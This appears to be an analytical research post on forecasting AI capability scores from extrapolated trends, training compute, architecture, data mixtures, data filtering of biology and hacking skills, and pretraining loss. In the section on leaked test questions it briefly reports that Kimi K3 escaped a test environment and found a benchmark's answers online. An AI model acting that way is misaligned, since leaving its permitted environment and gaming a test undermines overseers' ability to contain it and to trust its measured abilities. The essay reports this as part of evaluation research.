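A simple way to estimate the standard deviation is to repeat the extrapolation from past dates and measure the errors. Each forecast below starts from the record at the time and assumes that progress continues at the pace seen until then. That pace is 8.3 points a year for September 2024, 14.4 for June 2025, and 14 for June 2026.

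| Forecast made in | For | Forecast record | Actual record | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | March 2025 | 136 | 143 | 7 too low |
| September 2024 | September 2025 | 140 | 150 | 10 too low |
| June 2025 | December 2025 | 155 | 155 | Under 1 |
| June 2025 | June 2026 | 162 | 162 | Under 1 |
| June 2026 | November 2026 | 168 | 174 | 6 too low |

The root-mean-square error is about 5 points for the forecasts made five or six months ahead and about 7 for those made a year ahead. The change in Epoch's method may account for up to 2 points of the latest error, but removing them hardly alters the result.

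The sample is very small. It includes September 2024 because that was a bad time to extrapolate, which probably makes the estimate too high. But the scores come from later versions of the index, after much of the measurement error had been corrected, which makes the estimate too low.

Two other figures help check this estimate. Epoch's interval implies a standard deviation of about 3 points, but it assumes that the current pace continues, so 3 points is better treated as a minimum. The spread of Manifold's odds in March and April 2026 implies 7 or 8 points for a forecast about nine months ahead, although small markets tend to put too much probability on extreme outcomes.

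A standard deviation of 6 points is therefore reasonable for a forecast six to twelve months ahead, with 5 at the near end and 7 at the far end. Forecasting one company's next model adds little uncertainty, because an independent error of 1.9 points raises 6 only to 6.3. For a threshold in a single field such as hacking, 8 may be safer, because the Cybench errors were large. The forecasts in the table that missed by a lot were all too low, so it may also be worth raising the central estimate by a point or two, but two surprises are too few to justify adding their full average.

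## Training compute and architecture

The trend line predicts the next model's score if that model brings the usual amount of progress. A model trained with much more compute than usual, or with a recipe that needs much less compute to get the same result, should score above the trend. The developer knows both the compute and the recipe, but an outsider must estimate the compute from public clues and usually has even fewer clues about the recipe.

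### Ways to estimate training compute

If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data, the estimate is simple:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as a token passes through the network, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A *sparse expert model*, also called a mixture of experts, sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the analyst counts only the *active* parameters that a token uses. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from a small AI company, applies the formula to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and gets 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 48.9 billion active parameters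 and 33 trillion tokens.

For most frontier models the analyst knows neither number and has to start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice, after delays from memory and networking. According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills gaps in its database, utilisation is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs.

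An analyst can also estimate a run's compute from its cost and the price of a chip-hour, but companies seldom report what a single run cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing that year went to experiments. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that figure is even less useful for estimating one run's cost because it covers all of the company's computing and infrastructure.

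Once a model is for sale, its price and speed are clues to its size, because generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. But the price includes an unknown profit margin, and the analyst still has to guess the number of training tokens to estimate training compute. Epoch AI also estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to the scores of models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would normally produce the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model was trained about as efficiently as the others, so Epoch advises against using these estimates to study how compute affects scores.

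Outside forecasters learn a model's price, speed and scores too late to use them in a forecast. While the model is in training, their only evidence is the company's hardware, its spending and what it says publicly.

### A worked estimate

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is an example of how errors in a hardware estimate combine. Epoch AI gives 10th and 90th percentiles for the number of Nvidia H100 chips and the length of the training run, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. The table also treats the ends of the usual utilisation range as 10th and 90th percentiles. The middle values are geometric means because the inputs are multiplied together.

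| Input | Low | High | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 50% | 39% |

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that rate, a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 3 million H100-days.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the variances of independent errors add. An 80% interval spans about 2.56 standard deviations, so the standard deviation for the number of chips is ln(2.5) / 2.56, or 0.36. It is 0.24 for the number of days and 0.20 for utilisation, and the combined standard deviation is 0.47. The 90% range is 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 2.2 either side of the central estimate. Most of the error comes from the number of chips. The calculation also assumes 16-bit arithmetic. H100s are about twice as fast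 at 8 bits, so the true figure could be nearly double if OpenAI used that format.

The same inputs give a cost of about $390 million at Epoch's range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. An analyst who assumed that the whole $5 billion went into this run would have overestimated its compute by a factor of about 13.

The inputs are weaker for a newer model, Anthropic's Mythos. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that its training took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The post assumes that Anthropic had 1 to 2 gigawatts of computing in late 2025 and used 300 megawatts of it, enough for 200,000 H100s, to train Mythos for three months at 40% utilisation. If Anthropic used twice the power for twice as long, the estimate is too low by a factor of four.

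Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how far off they might be. The factors are 90% intervals:

- **Confident:** within a factor of 3. The developer reported the figures, or the analyst had to make only a minor assumption, such as the utilisation.
- **Likely:** within a factor of 10.
- **Speculative:** within a factor of 31. The estimate depends almost entirely on plausible ranges for unreported facts.

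Each grade describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute may be better known than the grade suggests. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based on the model's published parameter count and dataset size. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is graded Speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware.

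### From compute to loss

A common scaling law splits the pretraining loss into three parts:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other two terms make up the *reducible loss*. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, uses central values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

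For a fixed compute budget C, a larger model leaves less compute for data. The loss is lowest when the two reducible terms stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, which requires model size N to grow as C^0.45 and the amount of data D as C^0.55. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 2.8 times as large and trained on about 3.5 times as much data. People at OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly knew this compute-optimal, or Chinchilla, rule before DeepMind published it in 2022. Before then, an outsider who knew a company's exact compute budget could still have misjudged how well the resulting model would perform. Buck and Anders think knowing the rule earlier would have helped them predict AI progress.

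If a developer follows the rule, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.15. A simpler law fits the whole loss, including the irreducible part E, as roughly C^−0.05. The two laws give the same percentage fall in the whole loss for a small increase in compute when about a third of that loss is reducible.

| Error in compute | Change in whole loss (exponent 0.05) | Change in reducible loss (exponent 0.15) |
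|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 5% | 16% |
| Tenfold | 11% | 30% |

The exponent for the whole loss shrinks as models improve, because the irreducible loss, E, makes up a larger share of the total. Magic trained models with one recipe at several compute budgets and tested them on research papers kept out of training. The losses imply an exponent of 0.049 between the runs at about 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, and 0.026 between those at about 10²³ and 10²⁴. With an exponent of 0.026, a tenfold error in compute changes the loss by only 6%. Forecasters who had the measured loss would not need most of this calculation.

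### From compute to ability

Ho and colleagues relate ability directly to compute:

ability = b + k × ln(compute)

Here b represents the quality of the recipe and k the benefit of more compute. The value of k was estimated separately within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models to keep the recipe fixed. The estimates averaged 0.168 and ranged from 0.12 to 0.20.

Ho and colleagues measure ability on a scale with different units from the ECI. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 units apart on their scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points. The growth rates imply a similar ratio. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterwards. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the corresponding rates as about 8 and 15 ECI points a year. At 23 points per unit, a tenfold increase in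 compute adds about 9 ECI points, or between 6 and 11 over the range of k. A threefold increase adds about 4.

| Epoch's grade | 90% range for compute | Standard deviation in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 2.6 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 5.4 |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | 8.1 |

The last figure is larger than the 6 points of uncertainty in a forecast that only extends the trend, so a poor compute estimate used alone can be worse than none. The value of k is also uncertain, because it is based on only four models from each of the three Llama generations, all of which came before reasoning models.

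### Models with equal compute

Even an exact compute figure leaves a wide range of possible scores. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied about 7,000 open-weight models on six benchmarks. Many were post-trained versions of the same base model, with the same pretraining compute. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above the scores of 98% of models at any level of compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves were at 83% for IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% for the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems.

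Curves relating compute to the scores of the best post-trained models were fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next. Each curve was meant to have 98% of models below it. On four of the six benchmarks, which test knowledge and various kinds of reasoning, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of that target. So compute predicted fairly well how high the best post-trained models would score.

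Training compute was much less useful for predicting how far below the curve a particular model would fall than for predicting the curve itself. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could score 20% or 50% on MATH, and neither score would count as an error. This matters less when forecasting a leading company's next model, because the company will probably post-train it well enough to score near the top of the range. But compute was only moderately useful even for predicting the top. The curves' average error on later models was about a fifth lower than the error from using one fixed ceiling for models of every size.

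Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 98th percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of the improvement may have come from training small models on more tokens, which takes more compute. Even so, a forecast of mathematical ability based on an old curve would have been far too low.

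### What a hidden recipe can change

A sparse expert model can store a lot of knowledge in its parameters while using only a small share of them, and therefore little compute, for each token. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, another LessWrong post, estimates that a model using one parameter in 8 performs as well as a dense model, which uses them all, trained with about three times the compute. For a model using one in 30, the estimate is about six times. An outsider who knows that a model is sparse but not how sparse could therefore misjudge its effective compute by a factor of two, or nearly 3 ECI points.

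Developers can also improve the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, so that the model learns more from each step. Most such improvements seem to be small. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that most of the innovations tested gave modest gains that did not depend on scale. Together, these gains amounted to less than a factor of ten and made up about 10% of the total improvement at 2023 levels of compute.

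The largest efficiency gains came from changes that help more as models grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP, five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, gives a total gain of over 20,000 times. Most of that gain came from the switch to transformers and from the compute-optimal rule. For a time, only a few companies knew about one of these two changes.

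Magic's results suggest that large secret gains are still possible. In September 2026 the company reported that its private recipe matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times less compute. It credits tens of changes to the architecture, optimiser, training objective and data. The advantage ranged from 21 times on mathematics papers to 120 times on computer science papers. Magic was also catching up from a weak start, and its compute efficiency improved by a factor of 24 between July and September. An outsider who knew only the compute would have greatly underestimated the model's performance.

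Models with similar losses can differ in ability after post-training. Magic's smaller model roughly matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's loss, but after a short round of reinforcement learning it solved 31% of a private set of competition problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek's finished model. DeepSeek presumably used far more compute for reinforcement learning.

### How fast recipes improve

Researchers usually measure progress in recipes by how much the compute needed to reach a given ability falls each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a factor of about 3 per year from the prices of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end of the estimates and tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least training compute.

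| Estimate | Gain per year | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2× | Training compute for the same loss, from architecture and algorithms |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | Cost of running open models |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× (1× to 50×) | Training compute of frontier models |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | All training compute, including post-training |
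| MIRI | 60× | Least compute needed to catch up with earlier models |

Published estimates of algorithmic progress in pretraining range from 1.1x to 300x a year, partly because they answer different questions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that even the estimates near 3x or 4x a year, which appear to agree, measure different things. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

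The ECI trend gives a rough check on these estimates. If tenfold compute adds 9 points, a gain of 14 points a year requires about 38 times as much *effective compute* (compute multiplied by efficiency) each year. The largest training runs have grown about 5 times a year, so better recipes would have to contribute a factor of about 7.5, close to the estimates of 6 and 10. A 60-fold efficiency gain would by itself add about 16 points a year, more than the whole trend.

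The trend already combines growth in compute with better recipes, so an analyst can extend it without separating them. Separating them becomes useful when a developer departs from the usual combination, as happened with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.

### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and published its parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. Training the model, with 37 billion active parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a twelfth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 still matched or beat Llama on most standard tests. An analyst who knew V3's compute exactly but assumed Llama's efficiency would have underestimated its score by 9 or 10 ECI points. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the five months between the releases explain about 4 of those points.

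Much of the rest could come from sparsity. Llama 3.1 405B used all its parameters for each token, while V3 used about one in 18. That difference should be worth a factor of four or five, or about 6 points. DeepSeek's previous model was also sparse and its design was public, so outsiders could have allowed for this. Staff at American companies were therefore surprised at least partly because they underestimated a known method.

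Before GPT-5, OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that continuing this pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 instead very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. New reasoning techniques could cut the pretraining needed for a given performance to roughly a tenth, and competition left little time to apply them to a larger model.

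If an analyst had started from GPT-4.5's score and assumed that GPT-5 used 10²⁷ FLOP, about four times the central estimate for GPT-4.5, they would have forecast a gain of about 8 ECI points, with about 5 from compute and 3 from ordinary efficiency gains. The actual gain was 13 points, so the forecast would have been 5 points too low. If the analyst had then learned that GPT-5 used no more compute than GPT-4.5, the forecast gain would have fallen to 3 points at most, and the error would have grown to at least 10 points. The original forecast was closer because the analyst had overestimated the compute and underestimated the post-training, and the two errors partly cancelled.

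In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models were trained with less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than fiftyfold, which was its usual pace. The models trained with the most compute were often not the best.

### The size of the error

An outsider might know the training compute of a leading company's next model to within a factor of 4, with 90% confidence. That is less precise than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, which it made after the model's release, but more precise than the Likely grade. This uncertainty corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 ECI points.

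The training recipe is harder for outsiders to judge. Magic's comparisons suggest that two recent models, Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark, are 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as the older Kimi K2. If a company's efficiency is within a factor of two of what an analyst would expect from its past models about two-thirds of the time, the standard deviation is 2.7 points. Some of that spread comes from better data, so 2 points is reasonable for architecture and algorithms alone. A secret improvement as large as Magic's would fall far outside this range, so the analyst should give a large positive surprise a higher probability than a bell curve does.

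Not knowing the training compute causes an error with a standard deviation of 3 ECI points, and not knowing the architecture and algorithms causes one of 2 points. The two errors combine to 3.6 points if they are independent, and to about 3.5 if companies tend to use less compute when their recipes improve, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. A forecaster who learned only the compute would reduce the standard deviation of a typical forecast from 6 points to about 5.2. Learning the architecture and algorithms as well would reduce it to about 4.9.

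## The data mixture

Even an outsider who knew a model's compute and architecture could badly misjudge its ability in one field, because that ability depends on how much relevant material the model trained on. The average loss can hide this. It is a weighted average of the losses on different kinds of text:

average loss = sum of (share of held-out text × loss on that text)

Suppose virology papers make up 0.1% of the held-out text. A developer removes most virology from the training data, and the loss on those papers rises from 2 to 3. The model's typical probability for the right token in a virology paper falls from 14% to 5%, but the average loss over all the held-out text rises by only 0.001. If that average is 2 and falls with compute at the earlier exponent of 0.05, training with 1% less compute would raise it about as much.

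Errors about single fields also tend to cancel in a general index. If an analyst's errors in ten fields are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points. The errors may cancel further because a larger share of the data for code leaves a smaller share for other fields. Errors about a capability threshold for hacking or biology don't cancel this way, because the threshold concerns one field.

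### Equal loss, different abilities

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which parts of a training recipe determine how loss on ordinary text translates into loss on test questions. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from models they trained and some from public ones. For each recipe, the checkpoints lay close to a single curve:

test loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

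E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses the model could reach on the text and on the test, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. Changing the training data moved the models to a clearly different curve. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference, and changing model size or optimiser settings made almost none.

The table compares four of their models after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu is a collection of educational web pages, C4 is a general web collection, and PIQA tests physical common sense.

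| Model | Training data | Average loss on text | Loss on MMLU answers | Loss on PIQA answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 417M parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 2.24 | 3.96 |
| Llama, 417M parameters | C4 | 3.58 | 5.33 | 3.76 |
| Mamba, 421M parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 2.14 | 3.94 |
| Mamba, 421M parameters | C4 | 3.61 | 5.04 | 3.73 |

The two Llama models have the same average loss, but the one trained on C4 gave the correct MMLU answers about 1/22 as much probability as the other did. It did slightly better on PIQA. These models are tiny, so the gap between two frontier models could be much smaller. But an outsider who obtained a frontier model's loss would still need to know something about its data to infer how the model would do on a particular test.

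### What developers learn from testing mixtures

*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the standard way to choose a mixture. The developer does trial runs on many different mixtures and uses the fitted formula to find the best proportions for a larger model. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, add a term for the mixture to the usual scaling law:

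loss on target text = E + 1 / (C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + Cₖhₖ^γₖ) + A / N^α + B / D^β

Each h is one source's share of the training data, and the matching C and γ describe how much that source helps with the target text. N is the model's size and D is the number of training tokens. The mixture term contains neither N nor D, so in this version of the law a shortage of relevant data raises the loss by the same amount in a large model as in a small one.

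Shukor and colleagues fitted their laws to language models with 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on seven sources that included Wikipedia, scientific papers and code from GitHub. They then predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters trained on new mixtures. The average error was between about 0.3% and 2.5%, depending on the target text. At the exchange rates given earlier, a 2.5% error in the loss equals about 2 ECI points. But each source made up at least a tenth of every mixture used to fit the laws, so the results do not show whether the method works for a subject that makes up a thousandth of the data.

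Developers also need to know which mixture will give better test scores. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes and three random starting points for each combination. It then measured how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better for a model with 1 billion parameters. Results from models with 150 million parameters did so about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. None of eight methods that extrapolated from several sizes did better for the same compute.

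The accuracy of the predictions varied a lot between tests. Small models could predict the better dataset for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, using about 100,000 times less compute than the full-sized model. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions were hardly better than guessing until the full-sized models were partly trained. Some of the remaining error is due to chance. Scores from training runs that differed only in their random start had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points.

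A developer that has compared mixtures has a rough idea of which one is better, though it will sometimes be wrong. An outsider usually doesn't know which mixtures the developer compared.

### Removing biology and medicine

The clearest evidence on dangerous skills comes from experiments that remove one subject from the training data and keep the rest of the recipe the same. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a short final stage. The filtered models saw some of the remaining text twice, so every model trained on the same number of tokens.

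| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 25% |
| Biological threats, answer choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | About 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | |

The filter removed almost all the measurable knowledge on the harder version of the biology test and left general ability nearly unchanged. The model trained with a slightly milder filter had a general average of 57.9%, higher than the model trained with no filter, so the small fall in the table may be noise. The filtered models could still answer biology questions when given a passage that contained the answer. Knowing about a filter would therefore matter more to an analyst if the threshold test forbids web search.

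In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured the effect in terms of compute. When they removed whole documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 30 times less compute. When they removed only individual medical tokens, the factor was 7,000, and the model did no better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Both filters had a larger effect on larger models. The researchers found no noticeable loss on other subjects. If the earlier rate of 9 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute also holds within one field, the filters lowered the largest model's medical ability by about 13 and 35 points.

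These experiments removed knowledge that is fairly easy to separate from everything else. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit skills closely tied to useful ones, such as hacking, which overlaps with defending software. Another is whether models can learn dangerous skills from harmless data.

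### The filter in Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides some evidence on hacking. When Moonshot released it in July 2026, Fortune (2026) described it as pushing Chinese AI into "Fable-level territory". But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by British and American government institutes in which K3, across 41 tasks, built no attacks that could run any code the attacker chose. The leading models built 20 on average. An outsider who had estimated K3's hacking ability from its general ability would have greatly overestimated it.

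K3's weak hacking results may be due to its training data. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of *distilling* Claude Fable (training K3 on Fable's outputs), and The Decoder suggested that this could explain the results. Fable's safeguards block many hacking requests, so its outputs would presumably contain few hacking examples. Nobody outside Moonshot can check this explanation without seeing the training data.

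Three months later Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily as training continued. The company traced the rise to security material in the general data used in mid-training, a late stage of training on selected data, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release but kept general coding tasks.

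The company compared the two versions on its own set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
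| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the filter | 90.5% |

The filter lowered the score by 9.5 percentage points, which cancelled about a sixth of the 57-point gain from K3 to the unfiltered version. That fraction understates the effect on ability, because the curve relating ability to score flattens near the top. If the test's slope lies between those of ARC-AGI and WeirdML, the filter lowered ability by 4 to 10 index points, a little over a quarter of the unfiltered gain of 14 to 37.

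An outsider forecasting K3.1 Pro would have lost far more accuracy by missing the gain from further training than by missing the filter. But missing the filter could have led to the wrong answer on a threshold question. A forecaster who knew everything else would have wrongly predicted that the released model would cross 85% on this test.

The comparison may also understate what filtering can do. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security during pretraining, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning.

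### Leaked test questions

Training data can also distort the test itself. If a model has seen a share c of the questions and answers all of those correctly, and would answer a share p of new questions correctly, then

measured score = c + (1 − c) × p

A model that could solve 60% of new questions would score 64% if a tenth of the test had leaked into its training data, and 72% if three-tenths had. Depending on the benchmark's slope, the leak would overstate the model's ability by 1 to 2 index points in the first case and 3 to 7 in the second. The developer can search the training data for the questions if it kept good records. An outsider has to look for indirect signs, such as a lower score on reworded or newer questions.

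The error depends on what the outsider is forecasting. If a similar share of a public benchmark leaks into the training data of every generation of models, the trend in published scores includes the leak and may still predict the next score well. But the trend will overstate how close a model is to a threshold that depends on new, unpublished questions, such as those OpenAI wrote for Astra when it suspected that the old answers had leaked.

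According to Constantin, K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online. A model can also score well without either the skill or the leaked answers. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original biological-threat test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone.

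### What outsiders can infer

Outsiders can find or infer some information about a mixture. Licensing deals with publishers and code-hosting sites show which sources a company pays for. A company that hires many virologists or security engineers as contractors is probably buying examples or tasks in those fields. Website owners can see which pages a company's crawlers download. This information helps outsiders list the likely sources, but not estimate their proportions.

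Earlier models also provide clues about the data mixture. AVID (2026), a database of AI flaws, records that Kimi K2 failed 180 of 256 checks for leaked text when tested on whether it could complete excerpts from books. This suggests that many of those books, or long quotations from them, were in its training data. If a company's last three models were all unusually good at chemistry, the next one probably will be too, unless the company has changed its data.

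Synthetic data are much harder to infer, because a company can generate them privately and in any quantity. Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, but outsiders usually don't learn such details. They also can't see private code, whether the company wrote it or bought it confidentially.

Outsiders sometimes know that a developer filtered its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and that the developers of ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. Developers of general-purpose models have been less specific. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several had mentioned filtering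 harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filtering worked.

A company's stated aims can help forecasters when details of its data mixture are missing. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes Moonshot as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Forecasters can therefore lower their estimate of the hacking ability of Moonshot's next open model if they would otherwise expect it to match the best closed models.

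### The size of the error

Buck and Anders mention that developers of open-weight models keep their data mixes secret, but they do not think this is very important. They were considering what would be useful for safety work, but the forecasting evidence mostly supports the same view for general ability. In *Deep Ignorance*, removing a whole subject from the training data barely changed general scores. In the earlier study of 92 open models, adding details of both architecture and data improved predictions of MMLU scores only slightly. Leading companies can also crawl much of the same web and test their mixtures, so their overall results are probably more alike than their data.

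The previous section put the error from the whole training recipe at 2.7 ECI points and the error from architecture and algorithms at 2. If the errors from data and from architecture and algorithms are independent, their squares add, which leaves 1.8 points for data. For an analyst who already knew the compute, architecture and algorithms, learning the data mixture would reduce the standard deviation of a general forecast from about 4.9 points to 4.5.

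Buck and Anders' view is much less convincing for a threshold in one field. If an outsider thinks a filter is as likely as not, and that it would lower the score by 7 points, the middle of the range for K3.1 Pro, uncertainty about the filter alone contributes a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Not knowing how much relevant data the developer added, or how much of the test leaked, makes the error larger. The earlier estimates of 8 points for a single field and 6 for general ability imply 5.3 points of field-specific error, but some of that comes from post-training and from the tests themselves, so about 4 points is a reasonable estimate for data in one dangerous field. Learning the mixture, including any filter, would reduce the standard deviation of a single-field forecast from 8 points to about 6.9.

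## Pretraining loss

The pretraining loss measures the combined effect of a model's compute, architecture and data, so an analyst who knew it would have much less need to estimate them separately. Outsiders almost never knew it for a frontier model until late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within two weeks of each other. Outsiders had already formed views about OpenAI's pretraining from public clues, so the disclosures are a natural experiment on how much a missing input matters.

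### Calculating the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". With invented probabilities, and counting each word as one token, it looks like this:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 5% | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 25% | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 2% | 3.91 |

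The average, about 2.8, is the loss. Raising e to that power gives the *perplexity*, about 16, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Loss is therefore the logarithm of perplexity, and OpenAI calls it log-perplexity.

Code is much more predictable than conversation, because it repeats the same names and follows strict rules. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, equivalent to giving the right token a typical probability of 40%.

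### What a developer learns during a run

Before a large run, the developer uses trial runs to predict how the loss will fall. In the scaling law with separate terms for model size and data, only the data term, B / D^β, changes during the run, because the number of parameters stays fixed. Suppose β is 0.28, as before, and the developer predicts a final loss of 0.80, of which the data term makes up 0.10.

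| Share of training tokens processed | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If the loss halfway through is 0.84, it is 0.02 above the predicted value, and staff will look for a hardware fault, a bad batch of data or a poorly chosen setting. Real curves are less simple because developers often reduce the size of each adjustment to the model towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. Staff therefore need to compare the run with trial runs that followed the same schedule. An outsider who obtained the 0.84 without the predicted curve could not tell whether it was good or bad.

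Loss can also forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Weights & Biases, a company that sells software for tracking training runs, the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 relied on loss more than on benchmark scores. The team saw lower loss as a sign that the model had found more of the structure in its data, and a small improvement in loss could change the model's behaviour a lot. Predicting a particular test score from the loss takes further steps, which add more error.

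### What OpenAI published

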